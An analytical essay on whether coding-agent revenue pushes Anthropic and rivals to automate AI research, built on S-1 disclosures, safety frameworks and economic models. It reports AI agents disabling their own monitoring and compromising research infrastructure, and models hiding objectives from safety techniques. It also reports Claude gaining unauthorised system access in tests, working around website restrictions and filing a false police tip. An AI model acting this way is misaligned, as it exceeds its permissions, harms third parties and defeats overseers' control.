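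According to 虎嗅网's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), computing and infrastructure cost more than ten times Anthropic's revenue in 2023, 160% of it in 2025 and 48% in the first half of 2026. The 2026 cost was about $7.8 billion, more than in all of 2025. Customers' payments covered it twice over, whereas investors had paid for the earlier years. Mowshowitz calculates that the company has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. The $10 billion difference is close to its combined operating losses of $11.0 billion for 2024 and 2025.

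The S-1 supports the statement that revenue pays for research, but the computing bill includes the cost of serving customers, and the percentages don't show how much went on developing new models. Anthropic also kept raising money from investors, who were presumably paying for the prospect of future revenue.

The filing of October 26 is much more direct about the dangers of internal use. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, according to the company, Claude does a growing part of its coding and research, including safety research. The company warns that misaligned behaviour could undermine that work, plant weaknesses in later models or leave models "operating outside of our intended controls". It adds that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that it may become less able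 to measure how well aligned they are.

In June, Favaro and Clark wrote that people might "lose control" of the models. The S-1 instead describes models operating outside intended controls, which sounds more like a technical fault. But the S-1 is more specific about how this would happen, identifying the company's own daily use of Claude as the route. According to 虎嗅网, it also lists recursive self-improvement among the risks.

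*Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic also warns investors that human reviewers may not keep up with autonomous work. In the same filing, Anthropic says it plans to run millions of copies of Claude at once, which is very close to the automated research workforce that Chan and colleagues gave as a reason for alarm. Some copies would work for Anthropic's customers and others for Anthropic itself.

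#### "Closing the loop" as a business plan

Mowshowitz makes the strongest claim about the link in his close reading of the S-1. He writes that the core business plan is "closing the loop", which he equates with recursive self-improvement, and that Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. If he is right, Anthropic told investors that to stay in business it had to reach a stage that Favaro and Clark had dated "20XX?" and called "not inevitable".

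This is Mowshowitz's summary of the filing, so it needs some caution. Mills's account is milder. In it, Anthropic says its success depends largely on developing the best frontier models, and admits that capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" the matching safety measures. A company could need the best model without needing AI to build it, but the two accounts are easy to reconcile if Anthropic expects that companies will soon need AI to build the best model. The figures it publishes on its own research suggest that it does.

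Even the milder version comes close to statement (d). Anthropic warns that its revenue depends on having the best models, that developing them may outpace its safety work, and that the AI systems helping to develop them may escape its controls. Together, these warnings imply the incentive claim, but in the quoted passages Anthropic doesn't draw that conclusion or specifically name coding revenue as the cause.

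Customers and creditors add to the pressure to keep the product from falling behind. According to Nolan's account of the leaked draft, two unnamed customers supplied nearly a quarter of 2025 revenue, and many of the largest customers have no long-term contract. Rijo reported that by November the company's purchase commitments and leases came to about $895 billion, almost all for computing and infrastructure. That is roughly thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's pace. Mills reported that some of these agreements require minimum payments regardless of demand, and that missing certain payments could put the company in default on other agreements.

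Anthropic's legal structure works against the commercial incentive. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company, as a public benefit corporation, must balance stockholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects and against its stated public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, can elect a majority of the board. The founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters.

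Outside shareholders therefore can't vote to make the company go faster. But they can sell their shares, which would make raising money more expensive and reduce the value of employees' stock. The structure also doesn't stop customers from switching to Codex.

#### The November amendment

On November 2, one week after the public filing, Anthropic added a sentence to its risk factors about its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for the safeguards it must have as its models become more capable. Rijo quotes the company as saying that it "may imminently meet" the policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Anthropic based this on internal estimates and its expectations for future models.

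The sentence goes further than the company's August risk report, in which it judged that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. It also refers to a defined threshold that brings extra safety rules, so it is hard to dismiss as a general worry about the distant future. Investors have a financial reason to care, since those rules could delay a model or make it more expensive to run.

Few seem to have been put off. Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above the $70 to $78 it had indicated, and trading began on November 19. Ingram (2026), in *Things to think about as Anthropic stock goes up and/or down*, reports that the sale was to raise $68 billion, with another $26 billion from a private offering, after investors had placed orders for nearly $500 billion. (Investors often ask for more than they want when they expect a ration.)

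### OpenAI

OpenAI states the goal more plainly than Anthropic does. Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* reports that Altman announced the March 2028 target for an automated researcher in a livestream. OpenAI also set an interim target of an automated research intern by September 2026. Outsiders can check whether OpenAI meets these dates, which they can't do with "20XX?".

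On September 6, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay called *An Alien Mind*, and the company released *Research acceleration*, a report on how its researchers use coding agents. Both discuss recursive self-improvement (RSI). Willison called the day "RSI day at OpenAI" and joked that the phrase was the company's "new AGI", referring to artificial general intelligence, OpenAI's goal since it began. He noticed that *Research acceleration* used the abbreviation RSI without explaining it.

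Anthropic's S-1 includes recursive self-improvement in a list of risks, while at OpenAI it has become an ordinary term for where the work is heading. The difference partly reflects the companies' styles and partly the type of document, since a list of risks has to present things as risks and a report on research progress usually presents them as progress.

Whether OpenAI met its target for an intern depends on how "intern" is defined. By the middle of 2026 its agents could finish some half-day tasks, but often with human help, and they did very little high-level planning. That reasonably describes a capable intern, but one who could not work unsupervised for a week.

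OpenAI openly says that its product is also a research tool, and it uses this as a selling point, as it did when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex. Anthropic made a similar claim about Claude in its essay, but also warned about losing control.

The company has called the work dangerous elsewhere, including in its 2023 plan for automated alignment research. It later disclosed that agents had compromised its research infrastructure in July 2026. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) links to a report of OpenAI's statement that its agents had disabled their own monitoring. These specific admissions are arguably worth more than a general warning.

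OpenAI has not yet published a document like Anthropic's S-1, because it expects to be ready for a share sale only in 2027. Its disclosures so far have been voluntary. Axios reports that researchers at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology think policymakers depend too much on voluntary disclosures of this kind. Anthropic therefore looks more candid than OpenAI in late 2026 largely because the law required it to describe its risks, which took about ninety pages, and has not yet required OpenAI to do so.

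### Google, and a startup that sells the loop

In January 2026, Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis told Axios at the World Economic Forum in Davos that Google was exploring whether models could "continue to learn out in the wild after you finish training them". Axios called this recursive self-improvement.

Continual learning is related to automated AI research but different from it. A model that keeps learning changes itself as it is used, much as an employee learns a job. In automated AI research, a model writes training code, runs experiments and helps to produce a different, better model. The remark is weak evidence of whether Google connects its coding products with its research. Alphabet's figure for AI-generated code is more relevant, but it mostly concerns other products.

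Hassabis was cautious about how far the approach could go. In chess, which DeepMind's AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, a program can easily check whether a series of moves is legal, but he called the real world "way messier". The difficulty of checking results also limits coding agents.

Richard Socher, chief executive of the search company You.com, had no coding business but gave the shortest statement of the link. He told Axios in Davos that he was starting a company to work on self-improving AI. "AI is code, and AI can code," he said, adding that closing that loop correctly could automate the scientific method. Bloomberg reported that he was raising hundreds of millions of dollars at a valuation of around $4 billion.

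So investors will fund the loop without any coding customers. That counts a little against the incentive claim, because it suggests that money would flow into automated research anyway. But hundreds of millions of dollars is small next to the $17 billion that Anthropic's customers paid in a single quarter, and investors may have valued Socher's plan so highly because coding agents had already written useful code.

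### Warnings as advertising

Critics say that Anthropic's warnings are marketing, because calling a product dangerously powerful also advertises its power. The timing in June made the charge easy to believe. The Miami Herald's *Anthropic highlights danger of AI recursive self-improvement*, a column from the investment site TheStreet, noted that the confidential filing gave the company "the option to go public" and that the essay asked for the option to slow down. The column said Anthropic could believe in the risk and also see that a credible pause would favour whoever defined it.

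Leo Fan, founder of the computing startup Cysic, made a narrower argument in the same column. He said that if only a few companies could carry out a pause, it would begin to look like a way to keep competitors out. The State of Brand was harsher about Anthropic's offer to slow down if its rivals verifiably did the same, calling it "morally resonant, operationally inert, and excellent copy for a prospectus". Scientific American also reported that critics were unconvinced.

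The timing is weaker evidence than it seems. Anthropic promised in early May to publish on its internal speed-up, more than three weeks before it filed for a share sale, so it didn't invent the subject to go with the filing. It filed in June, though, so it was surely already preparing for the sale in May.

The usual reply to the charge is that a securities filing has to disclose risk. Mills and ABC News both point out that every company selling shares to the public lists what could go wrong. Leaving out a serious known risk invites lawsuits. In June, before the public S-1 existed, TheStreet's columnist proposed treating the warning as real if the language about slowing down got past the lawyers and bankers and into the risk factors. The risk factors do include self-improvement. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the filing, Anthropic would do most of any slowing down only together with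 the rest of the industry.

But a company rarely gets into trouble for listing a risk in its risk factors that never happens, so lawyers have good reason to include anything plausible. The obligation to disclose shows that Anthropic's warnings in the S-1 aren't just advertising, but it doesn't show how strongly the company believes them or that it will act on them. Fan's advice to investors to "price the disclosure, not the press release" is sensible, but they still need to interpret the disclosure.

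The specific admissions are better evidence. Mills reports that Anthropic disclosed in the filing that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One of them used a password it had found to become an administrator, collected more credentials, changed settings and accessed someone's personal information. This seems like poor advertising to a company deciding whether to give Claude its passwords. Anthropic also warns that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI accident.

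Mowshowitz makes the opposite complaint to the marketing charge, that Anthropic played down the danger in the S-1. He thinks it mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treated alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. The passage ABC News quotes supports him: "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers". It doesn't name Amodei, the chief executive, among those concerned, though he has elsewhere put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan.

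Anthropic's warnings are milder in its prospectus than in its public essays. This is a fairly strong argument against the simple charge that the company issues extreme warnings to sell shares, since the prospectus is the document used to sell them. A subtler version of the charge is still possible, in which alarming essays impress the public while a calmer prospectus reassures the funds that buy most of the stock.

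A warning can help sales and still be correct, so motive matters less for the incentive claim than the argument about marketing suggests. The benefit to Anthropic is a reason to check its warnings against outside evidence, such as METR's. So far, the evidence on AI research supports the direction of the warnings more than it supports the company's largest figures.

### The statements side by side

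The table sorts the main 2026 statements and OpenAI's 2023 plan by company and audience. "Not checked" means the company may or may not have made the point.

| Company and audience | (a) Product is also the research tool | (b) Revenue pays for research | (c) Automated research is dangerous | (d) Revenue pulls toward the danger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic to the public, *When AI builds itself* | Yes | No, it doesn't mention revenue | Yes, people could lose control | No, it blames competition between developers and countries |
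| Anthropic to investors, S-1 and amendment | Yes, its models write its code and do some of its research | Largely, in the accounts | Yes, and its own use of Claude is one route | Nearly: it needs the best models, and safety work may lag. Mowshowitz reads it as a yes |
| OpenAI to the public | Yes, as a selling point | Not checked | Yes, in its 2023 plan and in reports of incidents | Not checked |
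| OpenAI to investors, on Codex | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Google to the public | In part: AI writes half of its new code | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Google to staff; xAI and Meta to anyone | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

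## Whether coding revenue drives the automation of AI research

No frontier company has said outright that coding revenue motivates it to automate AI research. Such a statement wouldn't settle the question, since executives can misjudge their own motives. More useful evidence is when the companies made their plans, who paid for the work and how they divided their chips.

Coding revenue could speed up the automation of AI research in three ways. First, customers pay for an agent that researchers can also use, so sales cover part of the cost of a research tool. Second, revenue pays for computing power and raises the company's valuation, which attracts investment to buy more. Third, customers leave a company whose agent falls behind, so each company has to match the others.

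AI companies may also have reasons to automate research that don't depend on customers. Staff may believe that advanced AI is coming and that the world is better off if they build it. They may fear that whoever automates research first will gain a lead nobody can close. Automation may also be cheaper than paying researchers. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay from early 2026, notes that AI companies offer top researchers pay worth tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so a tool that does some of their work would be worth having even if no customer bought it.

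| Explanation | What to expect if it is the main cause |
| --- | --- |
| Shared skills | Research tools improve first at the work customers pay for |
| Compute | Research spending follows sales, up and down |
| Rivalry for customers | Companies push automation harder after losing customers |
| Belief in the mission | The plans come before the money |
| Fear of falling behind | Companies without coding sales race just as hard |
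| Cheaper internal work | Companies automate once the tools save money, whether or not they sell them |

### The plans came before the money

OpenAI announced its plan to build an automated alignment researcher in 2023, two years before coding agents earned much, so coding revenue can't have prompted the plan. It could still have paid for building the tool.

Suppose an agent costs *D* to develop, saves the company *S* in its own research and earns *R* from customers. The company gains from building the agent if *S* + *R* is greater than *D*. If *S* alone is greater than *D*, it gains even without customers, so revenue changes the decision only when the internal savings don't cover the development cost.

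AI coding tools probably didn't speed up AI research in early 2025. In METR's trial that spring, they slowed programmers down, though those programmers didn't work at AI companies. Customers who paid for Claude Code that year were funding a tool whose value to researchers was still unproven.

By late 2026 the savings were much larger. Anthropic spent about $6.5 billion on computing for research in the first half of the year, by the lower of two reported figures, which is an annual rate of $13 billion. If AI made that research about 1.7 times as fast, as METR's estimates imply, matching that pace without AI would have cost at least another $9 billion a year, and probably a lot more, because doubling a research budget doesn't double the results. Those savings alone could justify a very expensive agent.

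If this is right, revenue mattered most in 2025 and matters less as the tools improve. But companies also spend money because they expect future savings, which weakens the argument. Anthropic and OpenAI both expected very capable models well before they had them, and a company with that belief and patient investors might have built the same agent in 2025 without any customers.

### Companies with little coding revenue

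Hyperdimensional describes AI agents that build their own successors as an explicit, public milestone for every frontier lab. Those labs include Google, which earns most of its money from advertising, and OpenAI, which still earned most of its revenue from consumers when it set its March 2028 target for an automated researcher. In January 2026, Richard Socher was raising money for a self-improvement startup that had no coding business.

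Companies don't need coding revenue to want automated research, which rules out the strongest version of the incentive claim. This is good evidence that belief in the technology and fear of falling behind motivate them. But pursuing the research takes money. If Socher raised $500 million, it would cover about two weeks of Anthropic's research computing at the pace of early 2026.

Google has plenty of income from sources other than coding. Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*, reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon outperformed Claude Opus 5.5 on several benchmarks. This suggests that a company can stay at the frontier on advertising money, and that the size of its income matters more than the source. Anthropic has no advertising business, so it relies on coding customers for that income.

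The comparison can't show whether coding revenue makes a company automate *faster*, because METR's estimate that the pace had doubled covers only Anthropic. Testing this would require the same measure of research speed at several companies with different amounts of coding revenue.

There is also little evidence that rivalry drives the automation of AI research. When users shifted toward Codex in the summer of 2026, Anthropic responded to customers by raising its usage limits and releasing a model that was cheaper per task. Its internal use of Claude, valued at list prices, had already been doubling about once a month on average since January, so there is no sign that competition from Codex triggered that growth. However, an average over eight months could hide a change of pace in the summer.

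### Who has paid for the computing power

Most of Anthropic's computing goes to research. In the first half of 2026, the company spent $2.4 billion on computing to serve customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) gives a lower total of $8.9 billion, with less than a third of it for customers.

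These totals differ, perhaps because the $9.7 billion includes costs other than chips. Downing's smaller total leaves about $6.5 billion for research, if everything not spent on serving customers went to research. On either set of figures, research used between 70% and 80% of the computing.

Coding customers could have paid for much of the research computing if coding brought in half of first-half revenue, or about $8.1 billion. That share is plausible but not established. *Anthropic’s S-1 embodies all the contradictions of the AI boom* (Garfinkle, 2026) puts the marketing budget at over $3 billion. Subtracting half of that budget and half the cost of serving customers leaves about $5.4 billion, which would cover between 55% and 85% of the research computing. Salaries would use up some of this money, so the true contribution is smaller but still large.

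Until the end of 2025 investors had paid for much of this, but Anthropic's spending in 2026 no longer relied mainly on them. Mowshowitz puts the company's cash flow for the first half of the year at plus $3.9 billion, and by October it had spent only about $10 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. The usual view, that investors still pay, probably does describe much of the industry. Cunningham, who works at METR, and eight co-authors write that expectations largely finance AI companies' budgets, more than current revenue does. (*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), models the whole feedback loop, which I discuss below.)

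Anthropic (2026) announced on November 20 that its initial public offering had closed, with 1.127 billion shares sold at $83 each. The company received about $91.6 billion from the offering and another $26.0 billion from a private placement, according to overfeed.news' *Anthropic announces closing of initial public offering* (2026). That brings the capital raised to about $259 billion, compared with revenue of about $38 billion from the start of 2025 to the end of September 2026.

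Customers may matter more than those two numbers suggest, because investors seem to have valued Anthropic largely on its sales. They valued it at $965 billion in May, when run-rate revenue had just passed $47 billion. The offering valued it at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*), when run-rate revenue was about $81 billion. Both valuations are close to 20 times run-rate revenue. The $117.6 billion that Anthropic received in November comes to $1.45 for each dollar of run-rate revenue, in addition to the revenue itself.

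Two valuations are too few to establish a general rule, and investors pay for more than coding. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) reports that OpenAI's latest, reduced target for its own valuation is $1.25 trillion. That would be up to 31 times its revenue run rate of just over $40 billion that summer, even though OpenAI earns a smaller share of its revenue from coding. The valuation is only a target, and OpenAI's revenue has presumably grown since.

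#### Commitments that need revenue to continue

Anthropic has committed to spend far more than it has spent so far. Its purchase commitments and leases total about $895 billion, and it owes much of this regardless of how much its customers use Claude. Its cash, about $249 billion after the share sale, would cover 28% of this. The remaining $650 billion or so has to come from customers, lenders or new investors.

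Customers have committed far less in return. Kahn reports that at the end of June Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to deliver, roughly an eightieth of its own commitments. Many customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic told investors that "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its obligations, and that it expected growth to slow.

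In 2023 Anthropic could have decided to sell less and do research at a modest scale. It can't easily do that after signing these contracts, because it needs a great deal of revenue just to keep the chips it has ordered. Coding is very probably the largest use of its models, so it needs to keep selling coding agents, and customers will keep buying them only if the agents keep improving.

That pressure encourages automated research because better models sell more and agents now help to build them. The pressure isn't specific to automated research, since a company that owed $895 billion for chips would need to sell more even if it had no research agents.

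Anthropic also depends on Amazon, Google and Microsoft for computing, and all three invest in it, buy its models and compete with it. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports the company's warning that these suppliers could put their own needs first. To depend on them less, Anthropic has begun leasing its own data centres through partners, for $125.2 billion in rent over five years. It has also agreed to rent up to $120.5 billion of computing from SpaceX through 2029.

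### Customers and researchers want the same chips

Chips serving customers can't run experiments at the same time, so demand for coding agents can slow research in the short run. Whether it speeds up research later depends on how much computing power the revenue buys.

Take a company with 100 units of computing power, 70 for research and 30 for customers. Each unit costs $1 million a year under a long contract. The company moves 10 units from research to customers. If each unit brings in *v* million dollars of revenue a year, a share *k* of that is left to spend on computing after marketing, staff and other costs, and new computing costs *m* times the long-contract price, the company can buy back

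10 × *vk*/*m*

units. It comes out ahead when *vk* is greater than *m*.

Anthropic's accounts suggest that *v* is about $6.80 per dollar of computing, since in the first half of 2026 it earned $16.3 billion from $2.4 billion of computing for customers. A *k* of one half seems reasonable, since marketing alone took almost a fifth of revenue. The value of *m* is harder to estimate. Rijo quotes Anthropic as saying that short-term computing "currently costs significantly more" than computing under its multi-year contracts, and the table assumes that it costs twice as much.

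| Situation | Revenue per unit, *v* ($ million) | Units bought back within the year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Customers are queueing for capacity | 6.8 | 17 |
| Competition forces prices down by 40% | 4.1 | 10 |
| Only a quarter of the extra capacity sells | 1.7 | 4 |
| The extra capacity goes to flat-fee subscribers who pay no more | 0 | 0 |
| Customers are queueing, but no chips are for sale at short notice | 6.8 | 0 |

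In the first situation research gains quickly. If customers pay monthly and the company rents by the month, research is 10 units short in the first month and 7 units ahead from the second, so it averages 5.6 extra units over the year.

The last row has the same paying customers but the opposite result. Deutscher reports that Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months before it needs it. If that is the only way to get chips, research goes without its 10 units for at least a year, however much money comes in. After that, the same revenue would buy 34 units at the ordinary price, so coding demand would slow research this year and speed it up a lot the year after.

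Anthropic's third quarter of 2026 was somewhere between the first row and the last. The company needed more computing than it had foreseen and spent $5.0 billion on short-term contracts. It evidently preferred paying a premium to taking all the extra computing from its researchers. But some of the unexpected demand may have come from the researchers, whose use of Claude was also growing very fast, so the $5.0 billion isn't a clean measure of how much serving customers took away from research.

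The average *v* probably overstates what an extra unit of computing earns. If Anthropic could earn $6.80 on every additional dollar of computing, it would be odd to leave 70% of its chips with researchers. Either there is little unmet demand at current prices, or the company values research well above its immediate return. I suspect both are true. If the second is, present sales don't determine the size of the research budget, and the company is spending on models it expects to sell later or wants for other reasons.

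The supply of chips also limits the industry as a whole, so the 17 units in the first row have to come from another buyer. When companies are bidding for scarce chips, revenue affects who gets them more than how many there are. Over a few years, revenue also affects how many factories get built. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity doubles about every seven months.

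Researchers also compete for chips. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Chips running agents can't be used at the same time for the experiments those agents might propose. Hyperdimensional predicts that bureaucracy and office politics will continue to determine how computing is divided among research directions, a process that would be harder to automate than coding.

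### If the best models stay inside

So far, customers and researchers have used more or less the same agent. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to debate whether to keep the strongest models for internal use only. If a company did that, its researchers would no longer use the agent it sells.

At the early 2026 pace of spending, Anthropic's $249 billion in cash would pay for more than ten years of research computing, but its $895 billion in commitments shortens that a great deal. If the commitments fall due evenly over ten years, the cash would last a little under three years with no sales at all, until about the autumn of 2029. OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher before then. A real company would also have salaries to pay and worried lenders to deal with, but as a rough estimate, Anthropic could finish a project of that length on money it already has.

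It has that money because its agents sold, so the result of the separation test depends on which year's sales are considered. Research use in 2027 depends heavily on sales in 2025 and 2026, but only weakly on sales in 2027.

In practice, a company would keep selling its second-best model and hold back its strongest. This works as long as rivals do the same. If one of them sells its strongest agent, customers can switch to it with little notice, and the other companies would have to release theirs or lose the revenue their commitments depend on. Competition would then have a stronger effect than anything in the 2026 record, because it would push companies to release their models as well as to advance their research.

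The separation may already have begun. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on November 10 Anthropic told investors, in a second amendment to its S-1, that it had now met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up research. The company based this on the models it expects to build and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier it had judged that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Together, the two statements mean that Anthropic expects the big gains in research to come from models that no customer has yet paid for.

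### A model of the loop, and the choice it leaves out

Cunningham and colleagues put money into the mathematics of self-improvement, using a general theory of feedback loops that Davidson and three co-authors published in April 2026. They describe each link in the loop by an elasticity, which is the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1%. Three of these matter when computing power is fixed:

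- *h*, the response of a model's capabilities to better algorithms
- *g*, the response of progress in algorithms to more capable models
- *f*, the response of that progress to the algorithms people have already found, which is low if new ideas get harder to find

Progress then accelerates by itself if *f* + *gh* is greater than 1. Below 1 it fades, unless people keep adding researchers or chips.

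Next they let better models bring in money. Write *y* for the response of the budget to more capable models, *t* for the response of capabilities to more training computing and data, and *e* for the response of algorithmic progress to more computing for experiments and for running agents. The condition becomes

*gh*/(1 − *f*) + *yt* + *yhe*/(1 − *f*) > 1.

When *y* is zero, this condition reduces to the earlier one, so the compute route of the incentive claim depends entirely on *y*. Revenue can make progress accelerate when research alone would not. Suppose *f* is 0.2, *g* 0.6, *h* 1, *t* 0.5 and *e* 0.4. If *y* is zero, the left side is 0.75 and progress fades. If *y* is 0.3, the two terms that involve money add 0.15 each, the total is 1.05, and progress accelerates.

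The paper says that *y* can stand for a whole economy or for one company's revenue, and that such effects are already clear within one company. It leaves estimating this version of the condition for later work, partly because the loops through the wider economy are slower.

For the version without money, they roughly estimate from past growth rates that progress would sustain itself if each extra point on Epoch's capabilities index made research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model that came out alongside Claude Code. If Anthropic's staff really became four times as productive over that stretch, the gain was about 9% per point. A gain of 15% per point would have required them to become 11 or 12 times as productive.

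The fourfold figure comes from the staff survey, which probably overstates the gain, so the true return over those 16 points was likely below 9%. But the authors think the return has been rising, and their estimate dates from September, before METR found that Anthropic's pace had doubled, so I wouldn't take reassurance from the gap between 9% and 15%. I also wouldn't treat 15% as a precise threshold, because it assumes that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have each been tripling every year.

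The more serious gap for the incentive claim is that the model doesn't include any decisions. When AI improves, budgets rise and research speeds up at rates the elasticities fix in advance. Nobody in the model chooses to spend the money on agents for researchers instead of on more researchers, lower prices or a dividend. The paper distinguishes research that AI could do from research that companies actually hand over to it, and lists the decision to automate among the things it has yet to explain.

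A model that included the decision would need something like the above comparison of *S*, *R* and *D* for each task. Coding revenue would lower the cost of automating tasks that resemble customers' work but do little for other tasks. It might also raise the cost of using agents internally, since the chips they run on could be earning money instead. Most of the figures needed to determine which effect is larger are private.

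### The wider economy as the bigger prize

In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett gave a different reason to doubt the incentive claim. They argued that most of AI's economic value will come from doing ordinary jobs throughout the economy, and that research contributes less to growth than AI executives suggest. They also expected that by the time an AI could do all of a researcher's job, it could do most other jobs too. If they are right, a company seeking revenue should aim its models mainly at work such as accounting, sales and customer service, and only secondarily at AI research.

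Current figures give some support to the argument that coding revenue drives the automation of AI research. Anthropic's run-rate revenue of $81 billion is about nine times the $9 billion a year that faster research might conservatively be worth to the company. Coding agents have also been spreading into office work, as the argument predicts.

But the company doesn't have to choose between the two markets, because one model serves both. Agents that speed up research bring forward the model that can do the accounting. The more revenue the wider economy offers, the more a company gains by reaching it a year before a rival, so Erdil and Barnett's premise can support the incentive claim as well as undermine it. Software also comes early in the process of automating everything else. In May 2025 Erdil and Barnett published *How to fully automate software engineering* with Tamay Besiroglu.

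Erdil and Barnett's expectation about timing is a stronger objection, if it holds. If AI can't do research until it can do nearly everything, companies will have no early loop to exploit. Cunningham and colleagues model the opposite possibility, in which AI gets very good at a narrow set of tasks that computers can check, including improving algorithms, while its broader usefulness lags. The loop needs only those narrow skills. The evidence so far looks more like this than like Erdil and Barnett's picture, since agents can finish a week's worth of checkable engineering but still choose poor measures of success in open-ended research. The main disagreement is over how far the loop can run on narrow skills before it needs judgement.

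### Whether customers reward safety

The most hopeful argument is that coding revenue does influence the automation of AI research, and that its influence is good. A business won't give its passwords to an agent that ignores instructions, so companies that want to sell autonomous agents must make them reliable and easy to control. On this view, coding customers do some of the work of a safety regulator, and researchers get the same well-behaved agents.

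The claim that coding revenue drives the automation of AI research has some merit. A more reliable agent needs less supervision, which raises the seller's revenue, and unreliable agents are hard to sell in heavily regulated industries.

One test of the argument came on October 9, 2026, when Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. In one case that July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police marked it as spam and later called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. Anthropic judged the overall impact minimal.

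Customers often want an agent to work around obstacles. A programmer who leaves one running overnight doesn't want to find that it stopped at the first error message. Training that rewards finished tasks rewards this persistence, and an agent also needs judgement to tell a broken script from a rule it should obey. Customers pay for both, but they see the finished task at once and may never learn if the agent broke a rule to finish it.

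Also, the harm fell on people who weren't customers. A business that buys an agent will pay extra to protect its own files, but it has much less reason to pay extra to keep the agent from sending false tips to a police department. The actions happened in evaluations and internal use, where no paying customer could complain or cancel, and automated AI research would happen there too.

The incident doesn't show whether commercial use has made agents more or less safe, because we don't know how often such incidents happened with earlier models or how often they happen per million actions. Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which presumably makes some of them less realistic. Deutscher reports that the company is also considering requiring human review and approval for some research tasks that its models now do automatically. That would add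 supervision time to its own research, while its customers are paying to reduce supervision.

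## Autumn 2026: proposals to slow automated AI research and what they would cost

A rule meant to slow automated AI research can limit the models a company sells, the models its own researchers use, or both. A company that can't sell a new model loses revenue immediately, but its researchers can still use the model to build the next one. Barring researchers from using it slows that work without reducing sales at first.

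### The companies' own thresholds

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework that lists the levels of AI ability at which the company commits to adding safeguards. All three include levels for AI research.

| Company and version | Threshold for AI research | What crossing it requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles its earlier pace, plausibly in large part because of automation | Full logs of its AI development work, alignment checks, and outside review of any heavily redacted risk report |
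| OpenAI, April 2025 | High: like giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: a superhuman research agent, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running | High: safeguards before deployment. Critical: safeguards during development too |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Progress at about twice its 2020–2024 pace because of AI, or AI that can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | Tighter security, and a safety review before wide internal use as well as before release |

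OpenAI's High level limits only the product it sells. The Critical level also limits internal use, because OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires its safeguards "irrespective of deployment plans". The Critical level's speed test is much harder to meet than Anthropic's, since it requires progress at five times the 2024 pace instead of double. METR's estimate for Anthropic in October, about twice the previous year's pace, is far below that.

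*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an online essay, objects that OpenAI alone judges this threshold. For the GPT-5.5 safety report, outside groups tested the model's biological and cybersecurity abilities, but not its capacity for self-improvement. The objection is fair because the threshold could hold up the company's own research.

Anthropic's rules have changed the most. In its first policy, from September 2023, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and split it into two levels in March 2025, the lower being the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher. In February 2026, it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't reached the lower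 level, but admitted that ruling it out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it liked (Anthropic, 2026).

Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The policy now separates what the company will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic doesn't promise to do the second part alone. It must delay a model that crosses the research threshold only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk. Otherwise Anthropic says it would strongly consider a delay, but it doesn't have to.

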